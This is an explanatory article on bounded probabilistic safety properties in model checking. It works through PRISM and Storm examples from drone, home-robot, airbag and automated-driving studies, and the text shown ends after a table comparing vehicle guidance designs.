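# Bounded probabilistic safety properties in model-checking studies of robots and autonomous vehicles

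## What a bounded probabilistic safety property says and how it is checked

Probabilistic model checking computes how likely a system is to behave in a specified way. An engineer writes a mathematical model of the system that assigns probabilities to chance events, and states a requirement in a formal language. A program then explores the whole model to determine whether the requirement holds. The method dates from the 1980s, when computer scientists wanted to prove randomised algorithms correct. In *Probabilistic Model Checking*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) sorted about 400 applied publications by subject and traced the method's spread from those algorithms to communication protocols, computer security, biology and safety-critical hardware. More recent applications include robots and autonomous vehicles.

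Much of the safety work on robots and autonomous vehicles concerns bounded safety properties. Such a property is a claim that the probability of the machine reaching an unsafe state within a stated number of steps, or a stated amount of time, is at most a stated value. The horizon is that number of steps or amount of time, and the bound is the highest probability allowed. In "the probability of a collision within 100 steps is at most 0.01", the horizon is 100 steps and the bound is 0.01. The property needs a bound so that it can pass or fail. If it had no horizon, the probability would cover the machine's whole future, and for a machine that never stops working it may well be 1.

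### A robot with three states

An illustrative model of a delivery robot has three states: moving, finished and crashed. At each step, a moving robot crashes with probability 0.001, finishes its delivery with probability 0.05, and keeps moving with probability 0.949. Finished and crashed are absorbing states, which means that the model never leaves them.

A model of this kind is a discrete-time Markov chain, which consists of a set of states, a starting state, and a fixed probability for each move from one state to another. A path is one possible sequence of states, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its moves. For example, the probability that the robot moves on twice and crashes at the third step is 0.949 × 0.949 × 0.001, or about 0.0009. The probability of a crash within 100 steps is the sum of the probabilities of all paths that reach the crashed state by then.

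The next state depends only on the present one. This is a limitation because a robot's battery drains and its wheels wear, and the chain above does not track how long the robot has been driving. To model the battery, the modeller has to include its charge in the state, so that "moving with 80% charge" and "moving with 20% charge" become separate states with separate probabilities. Adding variables in this way quickly increases the number of states.

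What a step represents depends on the model. It may be a tenth of a second, a move to the next square of a grid, or a whole road junction, so "within 100 steps" means something different in each case. When real time matters, as it does for hardware with a failure rate given per million hours, modellers often use a continuous-time Markov chain, in which each move has a rate instead of a probability and the waiting times follow an exponential distribution. The horizon can then be any length of time, whole number or not.

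### Choices, and who makes them

The robot might instead have two speeds. The slow one has the probabilities above. At the fast one, the robot crashes with probability 0.0015 per step, finishes with probability 0.10 and keeps moving with probability 0.8985. The probabilities for the next step now depend on which speed is chosen. A Markov chain with choices like this is a Markov decision process (MDP). A policy is a rule that determines every choice, so applying one turns the MDP back into an ordinary Markov chain. Other authors call a policy a "strategy", "scheduler" or "adversary".

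*Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, a 2011 tutorial by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, explains that the choices in an MDP can represent a controller's decisions, an unknown environment, the unpredictable order in which parallel components run, or parts of the design that the modeller has left open. If the choices represent unknowns, the safe figure to report is the maximum crash probability over all policies, because it covers the worst case. If they represent a controller still to be designed, the figure of interest is the minimum, along with the policy that achieves it. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) calls the first task verification and the second strategy synthesis.

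If a single MDP includes both the controller's choices and the environment's, its maximum crash probability is for a controller that tries to crash, and its minimum is for an environment that helps avoid a crash. Stochastic games avoid this problem by modelling the controller and the environment as separate players, but this adds some complexity.

For the two-speed robot, the minimum probability of a crash within 10 steps is 0.0080, if it always goes slowly, and the maximum is 0.0097, if it always goes fast. With no time limit, always going slowly is riskier because the robot is exposed for longer. The crash probability is then 0.0196, compared with 0.0148 for always going fast.

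### Writing the property down

Most of the studies write their properties in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), or in the dialect of it that the model checker PRISM accepts. The basic form is P, then a comparison with a number, then a description of a path in brackets. The description uses a few operators. "F unsafe" (F for future, read "eventually") is true of a path that reaches an unsafe state at some point. "F≤k unsafe" is true only if the path gets there within k steps. So the property for the delivery robot is

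P≤0.01 [F≤100 crashed]

which means: from the starting state, the probability of a crash within 100 steps is at most 0.01. The same claim can be put the other way round with G, for "globally". P≥0.99 [G≤100 ¬crashed], where ¬ means "not", requires that the robot stay uncrashed for 100 steps with probability at least 0.99, and the two properties pass and fail together.

"Eventually" is a special case of a more general operator, "until". The formula a U≤k b is true of a path that reaches a state where b holds within k steps, with a holding at every state before that. "Eventually" is the case where a is always true. Until is useful when an episode (one mission, drive or task, from start to end) finishes but the model carries on. Suppose the delivery robot set out on another delivery after finishing, instead of staying in an absorbing state. F≤100 crashed would then include crashes on later deliveries,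 while ¬finished U≤100 crashed would include only those on the first.

Three easily confused forms of the P operator recur. P≤0.01 [F≤100 crashed] is a pass/fail property, so it is either true or false. P=? [F≤100 crashed] is a quantitative query that returns a probability. In an MDP, the probability depends on the policy, so the query becomes Pmin=? or Pmax=?. The pass/fail form also applies to MDPs. PRISM's *Property Specification* requires the bound to hold for every policy, so an upper bound is tested against the maximum probability and a lower bound against the minimum. An upper bound of 0.009 on the two-speed robot's crash probability within 10 steps therefore fails, even though at least one policy meets it.

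Forejt and colleagues point out that checking the pass/fail form takes no more work than answering the query, because the program has to compute the probability either way. But the query sets no limit, so a study that uses only the query has not tested the system against one. Readers can still compare the published probability with a limit of their own.

The literature also uses the word "safety" loosely. In the 2011 tutorial, a probabilistic safety property needs a probability bound but no time horizon. One example is "the probability of a system failure occurring is at most 0.02", which covers any length of time. Another is "the probability of terminating within k time-units is at least 0.75", which concerns speed rather than harm. A bounded safety property is narrower because it must have an unsafe state, a time horizon and a probability bound.

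### Computing the answer

For a bounded property the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Let x(l) be the probability that a robot now moving crashes within the next l steps. With no steps left, x(0) = 0. With l steps left, the robot either crashes at once, or finishes, in which case it never crashes, or moves on with l − 1 steps left:

x(l) = 0.001 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.949 × x(l − 1)

The first round gives 0.001, the second 0.001949 and the third about 0.00285. After 10 rounds the result is 0.0080, and after 100 it is 0.0195. In a model with millions of states, the program updates all of them at once. It keeps a vector with one probability per state, starting at 1 for unsafe states and 0 for the rest, and multiplies it by the matrix of transition probabilities k times for a horizon of k. In an MDP, each round computes a probability for every action available in a state and keeps the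 largest to find the maximum or the smallest to find the minimum.

Since the rounds count backwards from the horizon, the best or worst choice may depend on how many steps remain. The two-speed robot, for example, is most likely to crash within the horizon if it goes slowly while 12 or more steps remain and fast for the last 11. Going slowly keeps it in danger for longer, but near the end the extra risk per step from going fast matters more. A policy based only on the current state cannot follow this rule, so for step-bounded properties the program has to store a choice for each round.

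Without a horizon, the recursion is the same but has no last round. The usual method, value iteration, stops when the values barely change from one round to the next and takes the result as the answer. Forejt and colleagues stress that this stopping test does not guarantee a result within the chosen tolerance of the exact value. In their example, with a tolerance of 0.001, the calculation stops after 23 rounds at 0.74849. The exact value is 0.75, so the error is 0.00151.

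The delivery robot behaves in the same way. With a tolerance of one in a million on the change between rounds, the iteration stops at round 133 with an error about 19 times the tolerance. An error of that size hardly matters for a probability of 0.02, but it can matter a great deal when the event is rare, as it usually is in safety work. Suppose the robot crashed with probability one in ten million per step and finished with probability one in a thousand. The true crash probability is then about 0.0001. The first round changes the answer by one ten-millionth, which is already under the tolerance, so the calculation stops with a result a thousand times too low. The error is always an underestimate because the iteration approaches the true value from below.

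PRISM avoids this particular problem by default because it measures the change relative to the size of the number; its threshold is one in a million. PRISM and Storm, the other main tool, both offer interval iteration, which runs a second calculation that starts above the true value and works down, and stops when the two results are close enough together. For small models, both tools can also do the arithmetic exactly.

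A bounded property needs none of this. The program runs k rounds and stops, and the only numerical error is the tiny rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic. But the work grows with the horizon, and an hour of driving at ten steps per second takes 36,000 rounds. For continuous-time chains, PRISM's standard method, uniformisation, turns the problem into one about a discrete-time chain.

None of these precautions touches the inputs. If the 0.001 was a guess, the 0.0195 is a very accurate consequence of a guess.

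### What the horizon changes

The delivery robot's crash probability depends on the horizon only up to a certain length. The first column of results below is for the robot as described, at its single slow speed. The second is for a robot that never finishes. At each step, it crashes with probability 0.001 and otherwise moves on.

| Horizon | Robot that can finish | Robot that never finishes |
|---|---|---|
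| 10 steps | 0.0080 | 0.010 |
| 100 steps | 0.0195 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.0196 | 0.632 |
| No limit | 0.0196 | 1 |

A delivery lasts about 20 steps on average, and after 100 steps nearly every robot has reached the finish state, with only about one in 200 still moving. Removing the 100-step limit from the formula therefore adds about 0.0001 to the computed probability.

For the robot that never finishes, the crash probability is close to 0.001 times the number of steps over short horizons and approaches 1 over long ones. A crash probability of 0.095 is nearly meaningless for this robot without the 100-step horizon. The horizon matters most when nothing else ends the episode. A study of single journeys can omit it with little loss, but omitting it for a patrol drone with any constant, nonzero crash risk per step would give a probability of 1.

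With a bound of 0.01, both robots pass over 10 steps, though the second only barely, and both fail over 100 steps. The choice of horizon alone can therefore decide whether a robot passes, and engineers have had both good and weaker reasons for the horizons they chose.

### A limit in the formula or in the model

The modeller can also impose the time limit with a model deadline instead of writing F≤100. The robot gets a mission timer, a counter that goes up by one at each step and sends the robot to a third absorbing state, "timed out", if it is still moving after the hundredth step. The formula can then be P≤0.01 [F crashed], without a time bound, and the computed probability is still 0.0195.

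The timer and the formula's horizon give the same number here because they cover the same 100 steps. The timer, however, also builds in the assumption that the robot stops after 100 steps, for example because an operator recalls it, the battery dies, or a watchdog circuit cuts the motors. If that assumption is false, the model is wrong. With only a horizon in the formula, the robot may keep driving, but the property does not cover anything after step 100. If the formula has a horizon of 100 steps and the model has a deadline of 50, the property in effect covers only 50 steps.

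The timer also enlarges the robot's model from three states to 103, because "moving" now has 100 versions, one for each timer reading. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) describes this as the classical way to handle any limited resource, such as time or energy, with the drawback that the model grows with the limit. Storm also lets the modeller attach costs to states or actions and put the limit in the query, which keeps the model small and replaces one large calculation with a series of smaller ones.

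Anyone reading a published result therefore has to check both the formula and the model for a time limit. If the formula has no horizon, the model may still limit the mission's length, and the paper may mention that limit only once or not at all, even though its main reported probability depends on it.

### The tools, and checking by sampling

PRISM and Storm do most of this checking. PRISM, now at version 4.10, handles discrete- and continuous-time Markov chains, MDPs and several other kinds of model, including models with real-time clocks and models in which the controller sees only part of the state. According to its manual, the limit of its default method on a typical PC is between ten million and a hundred million states. Storm, which became open source in 2017, reads models in PRISM's language, so a study can run the same model in both programs. It also accepts dynamic fault trees,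 which are diagrams that reliability engineers use to show how failures of parts combine into a failure of the whole. Hensel and colleagues report that in a 2019 competition between such tools, Storm solved more of the test problems than the others and was generally faster.

When a model is too large to explore in full, statistical model checking can estimate the probability of reaching the unsafe state, with a stated confidence, by generating many random runs and counting how many reach it. PRISM offers this, with four methods for deciding how many runs are enough; Storm, as its developers described it in 2020, does not. One of PRISM's methods uses ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) runs to get within ε of the true probability, except with a chance of at most δ. Estimating the delivery robot's 0.0195 to within 0.001 with 99% confidence takes about 2.6 million runs by this method, or about 127,000 by a second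 method that accounts for how much the outcomes vary. Both numbers are feasible. For a crash probability near one in a million, with a margin of a tenth of that, the formula gives over 200 million million runs, which makes simple sampling impractical.

Another method works only for pass/fail properties. It keeps drawing runs until there is strong enough evidence that the probability is on one side of the bound, so it can stop early when the true probability is far from the bound. It needs a margin around the bound within which the user accepts either answer.

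Sampling works well for properties with a horizon. If the horizon is 100 steps, the program can tell by then whether a crash has occurred, record the result and start the next run. Without a horizon, a run may continue indefinitely without a result, so PRISM stops runs at 10,000 steps by default and reports an error if any are still undecided.

Choices are a more serious obstacle, because a random run of an MDP is undefined until a policy makes them. PRISM will still sample an MDP by picking among the available actions with equal probability, and it displays a warning. The result estimates the probability under one arbitrary policy. For the two-speed robot over 10 steps, the estimate would be near 0.0090, while the true maximum is 0.0097. With a bound of 0.0095, sampling would suggest that the property holds, but full model checking would show that it fails.

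## Drone and mobile-robot studies with assumed or simulated probabilities

Engineers who model-check a robot at the design stage have no operating record, so they estimate probabilities by simulating the robot's actions or choose plausible values. Many published examples involve small drones and indoor robots that move on a grid. Nearly all of them use only quantitative queries and set no bound on the probability.

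### The search-and-retrieve drone

*Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM* (Hoffmann, Ireland and colleagues, 2016) models a drone that searches an arena for objects, carries each one to a deposit site and returns to base. The drone may drop an object, go back to recharge, or make an emergency landing because of an internal fault. The model's state consists of the drone's position, its current mode (such as searching, descending or transporting), the number of objects still to find, the battery charge and the mission time.

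The controller is fixed. In search mode, for example, the drone keeps searching if its charge is above a threshold and otherwise returns to base. The team took the duration of each action from small simulations of that action alone. Positioning the drone above an object involves a camera and a navigation system, but the PRISM model represents it as a single move that adds time and uses battery charge.

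The first scenario had three objects and a mission limit of 900 seconds, and the second had two objects and 500 seconds. The first model has 116,191,709 states and the second 35,649,503. These are the results for the first scenario:

| Outcome | Minimum probability | Maximum probability |
|---|---|---|
| Mission succeeds | 0.6787 | 0.7610 |
| Drone finishes its search but misses an object | 0.1808 | 0.2617 |
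| Emergency landing | 0.0552 | 0.0628 |
| Drone runs out of time | negligible | negligible |

Only the emergency landing resembles an unsafe state, and even that is a controlled descent. Missing an object, the most common failure, harms nobody.

The model sets a 900-second deadline, at which the drone abandons the search and flies home. The drone rarely ran out of time, so a longer limit would barely have changed the emergency-landing figures. Its exposure to risk ends with the mission, as it does for the delivery robot that finishes.

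Hoffmann and colleagues did not set a limit on the probability of an emergency landing. An upper bound of 0.07 would pass and a bound of 0.05 would fail. PRISM would also report a failure for a bound of 0.06, because the maximum probability is above it, although the minimum is below it and the difference between the two comes entirely from rounding.

### Why rounding produces a range

The clock in the PRISM model counts whole seconds, but the simulated actions don't always last a whole number of seconds. If an action takes 2.4 seconds, the modeller allows it to take either 2 or 3 seconds each time it occurs. Ten such actions really take 24 seconds. The model allows that total, with six actions of 2 seconds and four of 3, but it also allows totals as low as 20 seconds and as high as 30.

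These choices turn the Markov chain into an MDP, although nobody makes them in the real system. The minimum and maximum over all policies should then bracket the result for a drone with exact timings. Timing affects the result because a longer mission drains more battery and allows more time for something to break.

The range covers only rounding error, so the true value can lie well outside it if the simulated durations or the fault probabilities are wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues also left for future work a proof that results for the abstract model carry over to the simulation.

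The team mainly gained speed. PRISM took between 298 and 813 seconds to check a property, whereas simulating 10,000 missions would have taken over two weeks. The gain in precision is less clear, because 10,000 runs give a 95% confidence interval about 0.009 wide for an event with a probability near 0.06, and the rounding range for emergency landings is about 0.008 wide.

### A check against the full simulation

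*A Continuous-Time Model of an Autonomous Aerial Vehicle* (Ireland, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2016) compares a PRISM model with the same group's detailed simulation of the whole mission. The setting was a laboratory flight space of 4 by 7 by 3 metres. The group assumed a 1% chance of a rotor fault per minute, a 5% chance of a gripper fault per minute and a 5% chance that the drone finds a system fault when it checks itself after take-off. They then ran 2,000 simulated missions with two objects.

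The PRISM queries had the form Pmin=? [F "fault"] and Pmax=? [F "fault"], and likewise for mission success. None has a probability bound or a time horizon. The mission limit is built into the model, where the drone can start only actions that would finish before the limit.

| Measure | PRISM range | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 0.661 to 0.891 | 0.875 |
| Probability of a rotor fault | 0.018 to 0.041 | 0.0335 |
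| Expected mission time (seconds) | 101.3 to 223.7 | 137.2 |

All three simulated values fall inside the ranges, but the ranges are wide. The authors suspect that rounding is the cause, since picking up an object takes 0.01 seconds in the simulation and either 0 or 1 second in PRISM. A policy that always chooses 0 can repeat the action without using any time.

The rotor-fault range follows almost directly from the inputs. In the PRISM model, a rotor fails with probability 0.00018 per second. Multiplying this by the shortest and longest expected mission times gives 0.018 and 0.040, almost exactly the reported range. The same multiplication for the simulation's average mission gives 0.025, but the simulation recorded 0.0335. Perhaps the two models treat faults a little differently, or the average leaves out some flight time. Both numbers fall within the reported range, so the comparison could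 not have revealed the difference.

Both models also use the same assumed fault rates, so their agreement is evidence that the abstraction is reasonable, but not that rotors fail once in a hundred minutes. The simulation has no wind, the drone detects faults instantly and senses its position perfectly, and carrying an object doesn't affect its flight. Ireland and colleagues also deliberately left gaps in the controller so that missions would fail more often. The 0.875 is therefore not an estimate for a drone that would be put into service.

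### Controllers chosen by the model checker

Giaquinta, Hoffmann and colleagues then used PRISM to choose the controller in *Strategy Synthesis for Autonomous Agents using PRISM* (2018). They removed the rounding choices from the model and added choices about what the drone does. In the simplest case, the drone still follows a fixed search path but can recharge at any time, instead of waiting until the battery is low. PRISM finds the policy with the lowest expected mission time. The query sets no limit on the probability of failure, but they also calculated how likely each controller was to succeed.

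They compared the new controllers with the old one in six layouts of base, deposit site and objects. The new controllers were faster in all six, and their missions failed less often. The table below shows three of the layouts, where the failure probability is one minus the published success probability. The last column is the mission time multiplied by 0.00018, the rotor-fault probability per second from the earlier model.

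| Layout and controller | Expected mission time | Probability of failure | Time × 0.00018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layout, fixed | 285.8 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| First layout, synthesised | 138.0 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Second layout, fixed | 252.2 | 0.044 | 0.045 |
| Second layout, synthesised | 147.3 | 0.025 | 0.027 |
| Fourth layout, fixed | 212.4 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| Fourth layout, synthesised | 83.93 | 0.013 | 0.015 |

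In all six layouts, the last two columns agree to within about 0.002. The synthesised controllers seem to be safer simply because they finish sooner, which leaves less time for an assumed fault to occur. Changing the assumed fault rate should therefore change the failure probabilities in the same proportion.

The improvement may be somewhat overstated, because each model places the objects at fixed, known squares and the policy that PRISM finds can time recharging to suit their positions. Giaquinta and colleagues recognised this problem when they later let the drone choose its search path, since a drone that knew where the objects were would fly straight to them. In that version they hid the objects, giving each unexplored square a probability of containing one equal to the number of objects left divided by the number of unexplored squares.

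*Collaborative Models for Autonomous Systems Controller Synthesis* (Fraser, Giaquinta and colleagues, 2020) extended this work and put the synthesised policies back into the simulated drone. It also listed the queries for the original fixed controller. One of them, Pmax=? [F success ∧ t≤T], computes the maximum probability that the mission succeeds while the model's clock, t, is at most T. The formula sets a time limit without the step-bounded operator, and the limit applies to success instead of harm.

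The models grow quickly. Giaquinta and colleagues' model of two drones that search a five-by-four grid and can also idle at base had 691 million states and took about four hours of computing. They had wanted to use models in which the drone sees only part of the state, and stochastic games to separate the drone's choices from its environment's, but the available software could not handle models of this size. As a next step, they suggested queries with several objectives, such as minimising mission time while limiting the probability of failure.

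### A home robot with a deadline

*Formal Specification and Analysis of Autonomous Systems under Partial Compliance* (Morse, Araiza-Illan and colleagues, 2016) uses a step-bounded formula in a study of a home-care robot. The robot shares a floor of seven by seven squares with a person who has memory loss and moves at random. It has to reach the person when needed, keep its battery charged and avoid collisions. The aim was to find how fast the robot must be able to move, and how much time it must have, to reach the person reliably.

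In the example query, PRISM computes the probability, under the best policy for the robot, that the person keeps needing service until the robot provides it within 20 steps, with the robot's speed at 4 or less throughout. A filter then reports the result for the worst starting state. This guarantees that, from any starting state the filter covers, some controller achieves at least the reported probability. The text gives the deadline as five time cycles, while the formula uses 20 steps. Five cycles at up to four squares each would account for the difference, though the paper does not explain this.

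They repeated the calculation for six speed limits, ten time limits and nine starting charges. With the lowest speed limit and the shortest time limit, the robot could not do the job at any starting charge. If the battery started above 5 units, three combinations were acceptable: a speed limit of 4 with a time limit of 4 cycles, 3 with 5 cycles, and 2 with 6 cycles. They preferred the last because a slower robot is safer.

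The analysis accounts for safety through that preference. The model leaves out every action that would cause an immediate collision with the person, so the checker cannot calculate how likely a collision is. It calculates the probability that the robot arrives on time, and the speed limit serves as a proxy for the danger.

Morse, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2017), in *A Fuzzy Approach to Qualification in Design Exploration*, added a third design variable, the charge at which the robot returns to recharge, giving 540 candidate designs. Here the person moves in each of the four directions, or stands still, with probability 0.2 each. The time limits run from 1 to 10 steps. They also kept only the designs with a probability of at least 0.9 of reaching the person in time, a bound they presented as an example and did not derive from any requirement.

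Morse and colleagues compared 0.9 with the maximum probability over all policies, so a design passes if at least one controller can reach 0.9, whereas the pass/fail form in PRISM would require every policy to reach it. They argued that the minimum belongs to absurd controllers, such as one that always drives away from the person. Using the maximum is sensible for a design study, but the 0.9 applies to the built robot only if its builders give it a controller that achieves it.

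To rank the designs that passed, the study scored speed, service time and recharging margin between 0 and 1 with fuzzy logic, which represents vague requirements such as "slow" as degrees of satisfaction. Each design's overall score was the lowest of the three. With a strict scale for speed and a very strict one for service time, two designs ranked first with a score of 0.029. With a more lenient pair of scales, the same two designs ranked first, but their score rose to 0.5.

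### Late arrivals and crashes in one formula

In some queries the robot has to arrive, arrive in time and avoid a crash, all at once. PRISM's *Robot Coordination*, an example on the tool's website, has two robots that start in opposite corners of a square grid and try to change places. Each move goes astray with probability q, and a crash means that both robots are in the same square. One of the queries is

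<<robot1>>Pmax=? [ !"crash" U<=k "goal1" ]

which asks how likely the first robot can make it that it reaches its goal within k steps without a crash, whatever the second robot does. The model is a stochastic game in which both robots move at the same time. The example gives results for grids of side 3, 5 and 7 over a range of values of k. Larger grids make a crash easier to avoid. There is no bound to pass or fail.

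The model records a crash only when both robots occupy the same square. This artificially lowers the crash risk on even-sized grids when the robots cooperate and the deadline is so tight that both must take the diagonal. On a 3×3 grid with q = 0.1, they meet in the centre after one move with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. On a 4×4 grid the diagonal has no middle square, so the robots swap the two central squares and the model records no crash, although two real robots driving towards each other along that line would collide. Counting swaps as crashes would remove this artefact.

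Another drawback of this kind of formula for safety work is that a robot can fail it without crashing. In PRISM's tutorial exercise *Autonomous drone*, for example, a drone starts in one corner of a grid five squares wide and six long and has to reach the far end of the same edge. Three squares contain obstacles. At each move, the wind pushes the drone to one side, pushes it to the other, or holds it in place, each with probability 0.1. The property, !"crashed" U "goal", has no step limit.

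The exercise includes a deliberately crude policy that flies the drone forward in the first two columns and left everywhere else. Working through the model by hand gives a 0.59 probability of reaching the goal without crashing and a 0.20 probability of crashing. In the remaining 0.21 of cases, the wind leaves the drone at the far end but one column away from the goal, where it stays stuck because the policy has no usable action. Treating the whole 0.41 probability of not reaching the goal as crash risk would overstate that risk by a factor of two. A formula meant to limit crashes has to refer to them explicitly, as F≤k crashed does.

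### Uncertain wind and an uncertain operator

The same tutorial also shows a more honest way to enter a guess. The modeller gives an interval for the wind instead of a single number, and PRISM calculates the best and worst results that the intervals allow. The uncertainty grows from column to column, as if the designer knew less about the wind on the far side of the grid.

If each gust probability is 0.1 ± 0.02 in the first column and 0.1 ± 0.04 in the second, the crash probability under the crude policy lies between about 0.15 and 0.25. The range for Hoffmann's drone also has a minimum and a maximum, but it allows only for rounded times. This range allows for errors in the estimated gust probabilities, which matters more when those probabilities are guesses. PRISM provides no reference results for the drone, and the wind probabilities do not come from any particular place.

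In PRISM's *Human-in-the-Loop UAV Mission Planning*, a drone photographs points on a road network while an operator checks the images and sometimes picks the next road. The operator's accuracy drops under a heavy workload and drops further after a set number of images. The user supplies all of these values except the probability of a heavy workload, which is set at 0.5.

The hazard is a restricted zone where flying is dangerous. The queries compute the lowest expected mission time and the trade-off between that time and the expected number of visits to restricted zones, but not the probability of entering one. The expected number of visits is still an upper bound on that probability, so a mission with 0.05 expected visits has at most a 0.05 probability of entering a zone.

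Nobody is likely to know how often an operator picks each road, so a second version of the model treats the operator as a player in a game who can choose freely. The published code for this version contains what looks like a typo, of a kind that model checking cannot detect. When a tired operator with a heavy workload checks an image, both possible outcomes are recorded as good, so the operator never makes a mistake in that state. In the first version, the second outcome is recorded as bad.

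### Comparing designs and estimating risk

In the drone controller study, whether a controller meets a safety bound depends more on the assumed rotor failure rate than the comparison between controllers does. If rotors failed ten times less often than the model assumes, the failure probability in the first layout would drop from 0.051 to about 0.005 for the fixed controller and from 0.025 to about 0.0025 for the synthesised one. The synthesised controller would still fail about half as often, because the comparison depends mainly on how long each mission lasts, which the model represents in some detail. However, both controllers would violate a bound of 0.01 at the assumed rate and satisfy it at the lower one.

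Comparisons are only this robust when the doubtful assumption affects each design equally. In the wind exercise from PRISM's tutorial, a drone that flies around the obstacles crosses columns where the wind is less well known, while one that flies close past them does not. The better route therefore depends on how uncertain the wind is, and part of the exercise is to find the point at which the better route changes. The home-robot study has a similar weakness. Morse and colleagues acknowledge that their probabilities are only as accurate as their model of the environment, and a different speed limit might be better if the person walked with more purpose than the random wanderer in their model.

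Varying an input in this way takes little effort once a model exists, and it identifies the inputs that are worth measuring. The search drone's rotor-fault rate is clearly one of them. Model checking cannot determine that rate, so stating a real drone's absolute risk requires a value from hardware failure data, flight records or experiments.

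## Vehicle studies based on component failure rates

Suppliers of electronic parts estimate failure rates for them, such as one failure per ten million hours, and a continuous-time Markov chain can use these rates directly. The automotive safety standard ISO 26262 limits dangerous hardware failures per hour, which gives engineers a bound to test against. The limit depends on the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), a grade from A to D based on how badly a malfunction could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction could cause harm, and whether the driver could still control the car.

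### An airbag that fires without a crash

*Safety Analysis of an Airbag System using Probabilistic FMEA* (Aljazzar, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) models an airbag unit from the supplier TRW Automotive in PRISM. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace the effects on the whole system. The airbag unit has two acceleration sensors, a microcontroller that detects crashes, a transistor that switches the airbag's power, and a firing chip. A second design adds another microcontroller and fires the airbag only if both detect a crash.

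An airbag that fires without a crash can make the driver lose control of the car. In PRISM's notation, the requirement against this is

P≤p [F≤T (fired ∧ ¬crash)]

This is a bounded safety property. The horizon T was 1, 5 or 10 hours of driving, and the paper does not explain this choice. The bound p came from a draft of ISO 26262. The draft's strictest level, ASIL D, allowed a hazard rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, or a probability of about 10⁻⁷ over 10 hours.

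Two further requirements covered real crashes. The probability that the airbag had not fired after 20 milliseconds had to be at most 10⁻³, and the probability that it fired later than 45 milliseconds had to be at most 10⁻⁴. These time limits are deadlines for firing the airbag, not periods over which risk accumulates.

The design with one microcontroller met ASIL B, the level required of airbags at the time, but not always ASIL D. When the model included microcontroller and power-supply failures, for instance, this design slightly exceeded the ASIL D limit for unintended firing at 5 and 10 hours, but not at 1 hour. The design with two microcontrollers passed every reported check.

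It is odd for a design to pass at 1 hour and fail at 5, because the bound grows almost exactly in proportion to driving time, so a hazard with a constant rate would give the same result at all three horizons. Risk that grows faster than the bound is typical of hazards that need two failures in sequence. Yet when the team traced one set of violations with the same pattern, combined failures of several components contributed little. Outsiders cannot resolve this discrepancy because TRW's failure rates are confidential and the paper reports only whether each check passed.

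The team traced the violations by generating counterexamples, which are sets of paths to the unsafe state whose combined probability exceeds the bound. The firing chip was the least reliable component, but microcontroller failures accounted for most of that probability. Adding a second microcontroller, as TRW did, was therefore more useful than improving the chip.

The team tested most failure modes one at a time, each against the whole limit, so ten failure modes that each reached a fifth of the limit would all pass, although together they would add up to twice the limit.

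The long horizons also took longer to check. On a model with 615,600 states, PRISM took 311 seconds for the 45-millisecond requirement and more than 12 hours for 10 hours of driving.

### Dynamic fault trees

The airbag team wrote its PRISM model by hand. In *QuantUM*, Leitner-Fischer and Leue (2011) presented a tool that generates such a model from annotated design diagrams. The tool's model of a TRW airbag unit had 3,249 states, and they estimated that a trained engineer would have needed days to write it. Another approach starts from fault trees, which many safety engineers already draw.

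A fault tree breaks down one unwanted event, such as a loss of steering control, into its causes. The leaves are basic events, usually failures of single components, each with a given rate. Gates combine these events. An OR gate fails if any input fails, an AND gate if all inputs fail, and a voting gate if a set number of them fail.

Ordinary fault trees ignore the order of failures, which can matter. Suppose a car has a main computer, a backup, and a switch that changes from one to the other. If the switch breaks before the main computer fails, the car loses control. If the switch breaks afterward, the backup has already taken over and the break has no effect.

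Dynamic fault trees add gates for such cases. A priority-AND gate fails only if its inputs fail in a particular order. A spare gate models a backup that stays switched off, or fails at a reduced rate, until the system needs it. A functional dependency makes one failure cause others immediately, as when a broken computer stops every program running on it.

Suppose the main computer fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour and the switch at 10⁻⁵. Over 1,000 hours, an AND gate gives a probability of 0.00095 that both fail. This is dangerous only if the switch fails first, and a priority-AND gate gives a probability of 0.00047 for that order. An ordinary fault tree with the AND gate would overstate the risk by a factor of about two.

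Storm turns a dynamic fault tree into a continuous-time Markov chain by letting the basic events happen one after another, starting with every component working. From each state, the failure of any component that can still fail leads to a new state at that component's failure rate. The states record which components have failed, the order of failures where it matters, and which spares are in use. In the example, if the switch breaks first, a later failure of the main computer leads straight to "failed". If the main computer fails first, the backup starts running, and only its failure then leads to "failed".

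The time-bounded query is then F≤t failed, as for any other chain. Storm simplifies the tree beforehand and exploits symmetry between identical components to keep the chain small. It can also explore only part of the chain and get upper and lower bounds on the probability by counting the unexplored part first as failed and then as safe.

### Three designs for keeping a car on course

Ghadhab, Junges and colleagues worked with BMW to apply this method to automated driving in *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019). The system they analysed perceives the surroundings, plans a path and controls the steering, brakes and engine. It has to be fail-operational, meaning it keeps driving safely for a while after a component fails.

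The study compared three designs. The first runs three copies of the perception and planning software and uses a voter to reject a wrong result. The second has a full-featured path and a simpler safety path that runs alongside it and takes over if the planned route is unsafe. The third has a main path that detects its own hardware failures and a fallback path that stays off until the main path fails. Assigning these designs to different sets of computers gave eight scenarios.

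The method is meant for real hardware data, but the team used illustrative failure rates and warned that they need not reflect reality or any BMW system. Each sensor, actuator and simple control unit fails at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. The main driving computers have permanent faults at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and transient faults, which soon disappear, at 10⁻⁴ per hour. A safety mechanism detects between 60% and 99.9% of the faults, depending on the hardware, and can itself fail.

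| Design | Probability of failure within 10,000 hours | Probability of reduced function or failure within 10,000 hours | Mean time to failure (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies with a voter | 0.016 | not applicable | 86,000 |
| Full and safety paths, three computers | 0.010 | 0.052 | 340,000 |
| Full and safety paths, two computers | 0.012 | 0.052 | 110,000 |
| Main and fallback paths, two computers | 0.010 | 0.016 | 310,000 |
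| Full and safety paths, one computer | 0.060 | 0.060 | 69,000 |

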